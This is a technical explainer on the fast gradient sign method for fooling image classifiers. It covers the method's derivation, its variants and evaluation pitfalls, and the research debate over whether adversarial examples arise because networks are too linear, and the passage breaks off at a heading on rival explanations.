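# The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

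## Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make an image classifier fail by shifting every pixel of an image up or down by the same small amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They based the attack on their explanation of why neural networks are vulnerable to such changes. The attack was also fast enough to make it practical to train networks to withstand them.

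A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values in a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which is a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. A probability of 74% gives a loss of 0.30, and 57% gives 0.56.

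Training changes the weights while the image stays fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel grew a little brighter. These rates, one per pixel, form the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y the correct label.

### The discovery of 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that they could make a state-of-the-art network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Random noise fooled the networks far less often, even in much larger amounts.

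Finding these images was slow work. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the image x′ closest to x that the network would give some chosen wrong label l. That problem is hard to solve directly, so, as Carlini and Wagner restate it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they minimized a mixture instead:

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

The first term penalizes distance from the original, and the second penalizes a low probability for label l. They minimized this objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that needs many gradient evaluations to converge. They ran the full optimization again for each value of the constant c they tried, looking for the one that gave the closest adversarial example.

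The adversarial examples also transferred between networks. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another that had a different architecture or was trained on a different part of the data, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

Nobody had a good explanation for this. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of inputs, which would almost never appear in a test set but are dense enough that one lies near almost any ordinary image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little regularization. They argued instead that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, so with enough pixels, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. If that is right, the slow optimizer is unnecessary, because the worst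 small change to a linear function's input can be calculated with a formula.

### Deriving the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues limited the attacker to changing each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If η is the list of changes, its largest absolute entry (its max norm, ‖η‖∞) must not exceed ε, so the permitted images fill a box around x. They based this limit on the precision of the data. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences smaller than that.

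The attacker now wants the η inside the box that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible. For a deep network no formula gives it. So replace the loss by its tangent at x, the flat surface that touches the loss there and has the same slopes. Writing g for the input gradient and n for the number of pixels:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The first term on the right is fixed, which leaves the sum. Each pixel appears in exactly one term of it and has its own limit, so the attacker can settle the pixels one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Put the choices back together and the answer is

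η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

and the tangent predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (ε‖g‖₁, in terms of the ℓ1 norm). The sizes of the gradient entries have dropped out of the perturbation. A pixel that hardly matters moves just as far as one that matters a great deal, since the budget limits each pixel separately and an unused allowance cannot go to another.

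Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.30 on an image with three pixels, at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. The input gradient is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), and the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The gradient's signs are plus, minus, plus, so the attacked image is (0.60, 0.10, 0.90). The predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.26, which would take the loss to 0.56 and lower the probability of the correct label from 74% to 57%. Using the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, would change the pixels by (0.1, −0.025, 0.005) and raise the loss by only 0.213.

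The attack needs one input gradient, which a single backward pass through the network computes. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients for training, starts from the loss at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, and the attacker continues the computation one step further to get the derivatives with respect to the pixels. This takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Estimating the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra forward passes for a 28-by-28 image.

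FGSM is fast because it uses only the tangent to the loss at the original image. The formula gives the true worst case if the loss is linear across the whole box, or if it always rises with some linear quantity, as it does in logistic regression. Otherwise there is no guarantee that it does. Suppose that in the three-pixel image the loss climbs at 2.0 per unit until the first pixel reaches 0.53, then falls at 3.0 per unit, while the other two slopes stay as they were. FGSM still moves the first pixel to 0.60, because the gradient at 0.50 does not reflect the change in slope at 0.53. That pixel now contributes 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15 and the other two contribute 0.06 between them, so the attack lowers the loss by 0.09.

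### What one step did to ordinary networks

The method's best-known example is the first figure of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The sign pattern on its own looks like coloured static, and the network labels it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Adding 0.007 times that pattern to the photograph produces an image that looks to a person like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the network's internal number scale. FGSM only pushes the image away from the correct label and does not target a particular wrong one.

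Error rates over whole test sets are stronger evidence than the single panda example. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three models: softmax regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per label and has no hidden layers; a maxout network, which is a deep network in which every unit outputs the largest of several linear functions; and a convolutional maxout network. The test images came from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

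| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deep networks got slightly fewer images wrong than softmax regression did, and were far surer of their mistakes.

The budgets in this table are a long way from the panda's. On MNIST, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a shift of 0.25 turns parts of a black background visibly grey. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice on other grounds. MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with a quarter-range shift, and people still read the digits without difficulty. That is a fair argument, but it supports a weaker claim than the panda does: the change leaves the meaning of the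 image intact, though anyone can see it. (The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to picture, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later reported that FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Variants

Three changes to the recipe come up constantly. The targeted step picks a wrong label and moves towards it:

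x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where plain FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69%.

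A random start moves the image a little before taking the gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, spent part α of the budget on random signs and the rest on the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise), then x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

With α = ε/2, their setting, a pixel ends a full ε from its original value if its random move is in the same direction as the gradient step, and returns to that value if the two moves are opposite. If the loss were truly linear, this would halve the attack's effect on average. Yet when they added the random start to the least-likely-label step, the error rate of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, rose from 69.6% to 80.0%, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that is linear throughout the box. *Fast is better than free* (2020) instead draws a starting point uniformly from the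 whole box and then takes a full step of ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that plain FGSM always lands on a corner of the box, with every pixel at its limit, while a random start can also produce points in the interior.

The iterative attack takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Clip moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest permitted value. *GENADA* (2026), a work on attacking time-series classifiers, writes this as min{max{x′, x − ε}, x + ε}. Starting from the clean image gives what Kurakin and colleagues called the basic iterative method, while starting from a random point in the box gives projected gradient descent (PGD) in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

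In the three-pixel example with the bent loss, the first two of five 0.02 steps move the first pixel to 0.52 and then 0.54. The slope has changed sign there, so the pixel alternates between these values and ends at 0.52. The other two pixels change by the full amount allowed, and the loss rises by 0.10, whereas FGSM lowered it by 0.09. Repeated steps also work on large networks. Kurakin and colleagues found that they fooled their ImageNet network on more than 99% of images when the target was the least likely label.

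### FGSM in 2026

FGSM remains the first attack most people learn. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main software libraries for neural networks, both teach it in their official tutorials, and TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* opens with the panda. Researchers also use it as a fast baseline well outside photography. *GENADA* runs it on time series, and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) runs it on detectors of network attacks. FGSM is the main gradient-based test in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which has AI agents audit clinical models. It is also still used during training, where its speed matters most because the attack has to run on every batch of data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares the current methods of this kind.

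Resisting FGSM is no longer strong evidence of robustness. The attack tests only one of the box's 2ⁿ corners for each image, so a correct answer there leaves the rest of the box untested. Even a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against iterative attacks had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget. They also pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. When pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so the 70% was high only because the attack was weak.

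The gap can be much wider than ten points. Under gradient masking, a model's gradient near the image no longer helps an attacker find adversarial examples, even though they still exist nearby. The bend in the three-pixel loss misled the one-step attack in a similar way. Training on FGSM examples can cause gradient masking. *SORA* (2026) describes extreme cases in which accuracy under PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises.

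*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advised that FGSM "should never be used as the only attack in an evaluation". Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, which adds that he and his earlier co-authors proposed FGSM to demonstrate the linearity of networks and never meant it as a strong test. Current practice follows the advice. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a comparison simple enough for students to reproduce, pairs FGSM with PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measures robustness with 20 steps of PGD from three random starting points and takes the worst result for each image.

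## Why linear models can be fooled in high dimensions

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. If x is the list of n pixel values and w the list of weights, that total, the score, is the dot product wᵀx. Adding a perturbation η to the image gives

wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη,

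so the perturbation moves the score by wᵀη, whatever the image. The gradient of the score is w itself, so the largest increase within the budget ε comes from the FGSM step η = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the linear explanation on this formula. The max norm of the perturbation is ε regardless of the number of pixels, n, but the shift in the score is proportional to n if m stays the same.

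A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, with mixed signs, and an aligned perturbation changes each value by 0.007, as in the panda example. Each value then contributes only 0.00007 to the shift in the score, but the total is about 10.5. In logistic regression the score is the log-odds of one label, and a drop of 10.5 reduces a probability of 99% to about 0.3%. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total shift averages zero, with a typical size of εm√n, or about 0.027. The aligned perturbation therefore shifts the score about 388 times as much as typical random noise of the same size.

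Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. A linear score depends only on how well the input lines up with the weights, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can outweigh a strong one that does not. Suppose every value in the example image is 0.5, about 70 times the size of the perturbation. If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, the image's contributions nearly cancel and typically leave a score of about 1.9, positive or negative, compared with 10.5 from the perturbation.

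Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. For this model, FGSM adds the same pattern, the signs of the weights scaled by ε, to every digit of one class and subtracts it from every digit of the other. The model has no hidden layers, so neither depth nor a complicated boundary can explain the failure.

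### Tanay and Griffin's objections

A shift of 10.5 matters only if the scores are not much larger. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score wᵀx can also grow with n. If we copy every pixel into a two-by-two block and give each copy the original weight, the attacker's shift and the score both quadruple, so fooling the classifier takes the same ε.

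Tanay and Griffin checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, with a little random noise added at both sizes. For each size, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier designed to leave a wide gap between its boundary and the training examples. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. They then measured how far they had to move the images along the weight vector to get 99% of them misclassified. The Euclidean length of the perturbation was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The perturbation was therefore no harder to see in the large images, even though they had about fifty times as many pixels.

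Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. Changing the image further in the same direction makes it a genuine member of the other class. The problem is very artificial, as they admit, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". It does not contradict the weaker claim, also in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples.

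Tanay and Griffin's last objection is to the MNIST result. The perturbation added to the panda image is invisible and looks like static, whereas the one that fools logistic regression is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that its pattern had no recognizable connection with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin argued that the weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7. If so, the attack partly erases one digit and draws in the other, and it is hardly surprising that a simple classifier misclassifies the result.

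### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin offer an alternative explanation, based on the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For instance, the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black. A classifier can put large weights on them with almost no loss of accuracy, because they barely affect the score of any real digit. But an attacker can change those pixels. Geometrically, the boundary has tilted along a direction of low variance, so it lies close to the data while still separating the two classes.

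They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at a right angle. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived the average distance from the images to a boundary tilted by an angle θ:

½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where i and j are the two class averages and the classes are of equal size. The distance shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 90°, and accuracy need not suffer. In an example from the 2016 paper, the data vary a million times less (in variance) along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the flat direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. If the other direction joins the two averages, cos θ meanwhile falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

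On this account, a boundary tilts in practice because the classifier overfits, using the low-variance directions to get a few odd training images right. The usual remedy is L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The score is the distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When the weights are large, correctly classified images have almost no loss, so training concentrates on the misclassified ones. When a strong penalty keeps the weights small, every image influences training, which then maximizes the average distance to the boundary.

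The experiments support this for linear models. On the 3s and 7s, the SVM's tilt was about 4° under the strongest regularization and 83° under the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. The weakly regularized SVMs had faint, noisy-looking adversarial examples, much like GoogLeNet's. Tanay and Griffin even produced such examples in the half-black and half-white problem by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise and training without regularization.

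They suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same thing. But the remedy worked only when the classifier operated on raw pixels. After PCA whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, a regularized SVM still had a test error of just 1.5%, but its boundary was tilted by almost exactly 90° and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answers. This is discouraging for deep networks, because most of their layers operate on learned features rather than pixels.

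### From n to √n

The formula εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight size m stays the same, but in neural networks m shrinks as n grows. Programmers normally choose the random starting weights so that a unit's output does not grow with the number of its inputs, which requires weights of typical size 1/√n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) points out that εmn then becomes ε√n.

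With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 1/√n are about 0.0026 each. The aligned perturbation now shifts the score by about 2.7, which is still 388 times the shift of about 0.007 from random signs. A shift of 2.7 in the log-odds overturns a prediction made with 90% confidence, but only lowers one made with 99% confidence to 87%. Going from MNIST's 784 inputs to 150,528 now multiplies the aligned shift by only 14, compared with 192 in the original argument.

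Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n rule holds at initialization for a wide class of networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In these networks, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as √n, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof requires independent random weights, so it does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent.

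The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks of the same size on each version. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on resolution, but the gradient norm on test images still grew as √n, and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. On the training images, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on resolution, even without a defence. Away from the training data, the gradients seemed to return to the large values they had before training.

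These results seem to conflict with the enlarged 3s and 7s, where extra pixels made no difference. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) helps to reconcile them using a "big MNIST", in which a block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. Ordinarily trained networks were easier to fool on the larger images, but the paper proves that enlargement does not make the problem harder for the best possible classifier. That classifier could average each block back into one pixel, leaving the attacker with no more than the original budget. Averaging gives each copy an equal share of the old pixel's weight, so weights shrink as 1/n and εmn stays constant.

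Ordinary training doesn't push the weights toward those equal shares. Copies of a pixel always have the same value, so each training step changes their weights in a fully connected first layer by the same amount, and the random initial differences between them remain. An attacker can exploit those differences by changing the copies separately. More generally, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that if the training data don't vary at all in some directions, the first-layer weights in those directions keep their initial values, and the trained network has large gradients there. Smaller initial weights or L2 regularization reduce these gradients. The effect closely resembles boundary tilting, but the tilt comes from initialization and doesn't require overfitting. Real images satisfy the assumption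 only approximately. In MNIST, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance, leaving a small but nonzero amount in the rest.

The effect of dimension also depends on the scale of the inputs. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) showed in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that a linear prediction's worst-case error is its ordinary error plus ε‖w‖₁. In one of their examples, the ordinary error tends to zero as the number of inputs n grows, while the worst-case error increases without limit. But the inputs in that example shrink as 1/√n while the maximum perturbation ε stays fixed. If the inputs instead keep a constant size, as pixel values do, the same predictor's weights add up to 1 for every n, and the worst-case error no longer grows without limit.

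So the √n rule answers Tanay and Griffin's point about growing scores, at least for networks whose weights keep roughly their initial scale. In these networks, the score of an image unrelated to the weights stays about the same size as n increases, while the aligned shift grows. Their point still holds for the half-black and half-white images, because there the weights match the real difference between the classes, and score and shift grow together. The rule also doesn't explain why the perturbation looks like a digit in one model and like static in another.

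### Image resolution in 2026

Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, so the experiment is clean but unnatural. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge. Their three collections were vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30, and AI-generated pictures labelled by which of ten generators had made them. For each collection and resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs), for a total of 192 networks.

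They attacked every network with many small gradient steps and recorded the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell about 6-fold between 64 and 400 pixels for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the generated pictures. Because these changes are squared, the typical change to a pixel fell by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.8.

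The √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall in the squared change if nothing else about the classifier changes. The most robust networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, showed smaller falls, which fits the weaker trend that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw after adversarial training. The falls for undefended networks varied widely, from 6.5-fold to 132-fold on the food and generated pictures. High resolution clearly made attacks easier, but these results do not show that the effect follows the √n rule.

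They also do not isolate the number of inputs as the cause. A larger photograph contains finer detail, which a network may come to rely on. One of the four architectures, built on the image model CLIP, became easier to fool with larger pictures even though it resizes every picture to 224×224 before processing it, so the number of inputs to the network itself never changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the images or the networks.

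## Whether deep networks are too linear

Most parts of a deep network are close to linear, although the network as a whole is not. Researchers designed ReLU and maxout units this way because it makes networks easier to train. For the same reason, they tuned older sigmoid networks so that the units stayed mostly on the nearly straight middle of their S-shaped curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a deep network to respond to a small aligned perturbation much as a linear model would.

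### The evidence of 2014

Their first piece of evidence was that FGSM works on deep networks, since the attack uses only a linear approximation. They also moved one image of a 4 by different distances ε along its FGSM direction and plotted the scores that a maxout network gave the ten digits before converting them to probabilities. The scores were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. The plot is weaker evidence about small perturbations, because it covers a single image and a line that looks straight over a wide range can still bend sharply near ε = 0.

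The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. If every network resembles the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, separately trained networks should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network on MNIST and gave the images that fooled it to two simpler models, softmax regression and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, in which the score for a class is high only near a stored point. When softmax regression also misclassified an image, it gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

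Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so both figures are high. The higher one fits the hypothesis well, but two models might also agree because an altered 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, or because both have learned the same patterns from the data. The RBF network's 54.3% is ambiguous in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the network agreed with softmax regression almost as often (53.6%) and inferred that its behaviour is partly linear, but they did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

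Goodfellow and colleagues also used the RBF network as their example of a model that resists attack because it is nonlinear. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This supports the view that the other models are so confident when wrong because their scores grow linearly. The RBF network is still a weak defence, since it got more than half the digits wrong, and a single gradient step on a strongly curved function may miss worse examples nearby. RBF networks also generalize poorly, and when the group tried deeper models with similar units, every one that was curved enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

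Finally, they tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. They averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when FGSM targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted just one member. The twelve networks clearly share the weakness, but they also had the same architecture and training data, so any shared cause, linear or not, could explain the result.

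### Following the path from image to attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis more directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, and they wrote an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. Between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph, their smallest convolutional network averaged about 2,600 linear pieces and their largest about 14,000.

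They then followed the much shorter line from an image to its FGSM version. This line crossed many linear pieces, so the linear explanation would fail if it required both ends to lie on the same piece. The line also tended to cross more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. On one of the two datasets they used, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36 for normally trained networks, although it was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines.

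Crossing from one linear piece to another does not by itself refute the hypothesis, because the gradient may barely change when one unit among tens of thousands switches. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described the scores as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur accepted that the gradient only needs to stay roughly constant, so they also compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image, weighting the pieces by length, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

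This is the stronger objection, because FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image remaining a fair guide to the rest of the path. But a large change in the gradient need not spoil the attack. Suppose the gradient for two pixels changes from (1, 1) to (5, 1). The difference is 283% of the original gradient's length, but the signs are the same, and each unit of ε now changes the output three times as much. The 250% figure therefore shows that the tangent is a poor estimate of how much the output will change, but not how often FGSM moves in a bad direction.

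Comparing FGSM with an iterative attack gives a better idea of how linear a network is, because the two do equally well on an exactly linear model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. FGSM's linear approximation was good enough to fool the network on most images, but FGSM missed adversarial examples for more than a third of them.

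### Linear and steep

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same network further on adversarial examples, its accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, nearly closing the gap between the two attacks. The extra training also greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around the 100 test images they measured. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, we would expect robust training to make them less linear, but in both studies the robust networks were more linear.

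To test whether low curvature causes robustness or is a by-product of it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and instead penalized changes in the input gradient near each image. The penalty raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) confirmed the gain in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, where a curvature-penalized network kept 37.6% accuracy under much stronger attacks.

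The puzzle largely goes away once we separate how *linear* a function is from how *steep* it is. A linear function with a small gradient is robust, because small changes to its input hardly affect its output. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived how both properties affect the distance to the nearest mistake. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the input gradient, and ν the largest upward curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic and curves most in the direction of the gradient, the Euclidean distance is

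(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1),

which approaches c/‖g‖ as the curvature goes to zero. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, a loss with no curvature has its nearest mistake at distance 1. A curvature of 4 brings it in to 0.5, whereas halving the gradient of the uncurved loss moves it out to 2.

Qin and colleagues separated the same two properties for the max-norm box. They defined γ as the largest gap between the true loss and its tangent anywhere in the box. The change in loss for any allowed perturbation δ is then at most

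|δ · g| + γ,

where the first term measures steepness and the second nonlinearity. They penalized both during training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their larger network had 52.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet the method reached 47% at 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

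They also showed that, for the usual losses, a small γ limits the gradient term too. One reason is that cross-entropy can't fall below zero. If the loss is low on an image and nearly linear around it, the slope has to be gentle, or the loss would become negative in the downhill direction. If a network labels an image correctly with 95% confidence, for example, the loss is about 0.05. If the loss were exactly linear across the box, it could fall by at most 0.05, so it could rise by no more than that, and the confidence would never drop below about 90%. Making the loss linear around well-classified images therefore also makes its slope gentle, so the success of these penalties is not evidence that steep linear functions are safe.

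A second complication is that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted class scores, while these later studies measured the loss. Logistic regression has an exactly linear score, but its loss is curved. In the earlier example, an attack lowers the score by 10.5. If the model initially gives the right label a probability of 99%, the loss rises from 0.01 to 5.9, while its tangent at the starting point rises only to 0.12. By the loss-based measure this model is extremely nonlinear, yet it is vulnerable because its score is linear and steep. So a strongly curved loss does not contradict the 2014 claim about scores. The difference between FGSM and PGD on ordinary networks still contradicts it, at least in part, because logistic regression would show no such difference.

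### Theorems on random networks

The best theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from networks with random weights. In a linear model, a random weight vector w is typically nearly orthogonal to a given image x, so the score is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Moving the image directly against w changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse the score's sign. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is roughly ‖x‖/388. Theorems show that certain nonlinear networks with random weights behave in much the same way, up to constant factors.

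Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any choice of random weights, following the gradient in very small steps reverses the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that a single step is enough for two-layer networks, including ones far wider than the input. They proved that the output and the length of the gradient both have ordinary size, and that the gradient hardly changes within a distance much smaller than ‖x‖, so the network is almost linear over the whole step. They describe their theorems as theoretically confirming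 the 2014 hypothesis.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), allowing a wide range of layer widths but still requiring a fixed depth. They also proved that suitably deep random networks can be almost constant, in which case an attacker cannot reverse the answer, so some limit on depth is necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extended the result to convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. One gradient step changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%, and the distance is again about ‖x‖/√d if most input values are not close to zero. Their proof requires fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth units, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

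Like the proof of the √n rule, these theorems assume independent random weights, so none of them covers a trained network. The random case is easy because the weights are unrelated to the image, and training is meant to change that. A trained network's score on a real photograph can be far larger than the ‖w‖‖x‖/√d expected for random weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and the changing gradients that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured are a reason to doubt it. Daniely and Schacham tested trained MNIST networks and found most adversarial examples within a few times ‖x‖/√d. This distance is similar to the one in the theorems, but the result doesn't show that near-linearity is the reason for it.

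### Rival explanations

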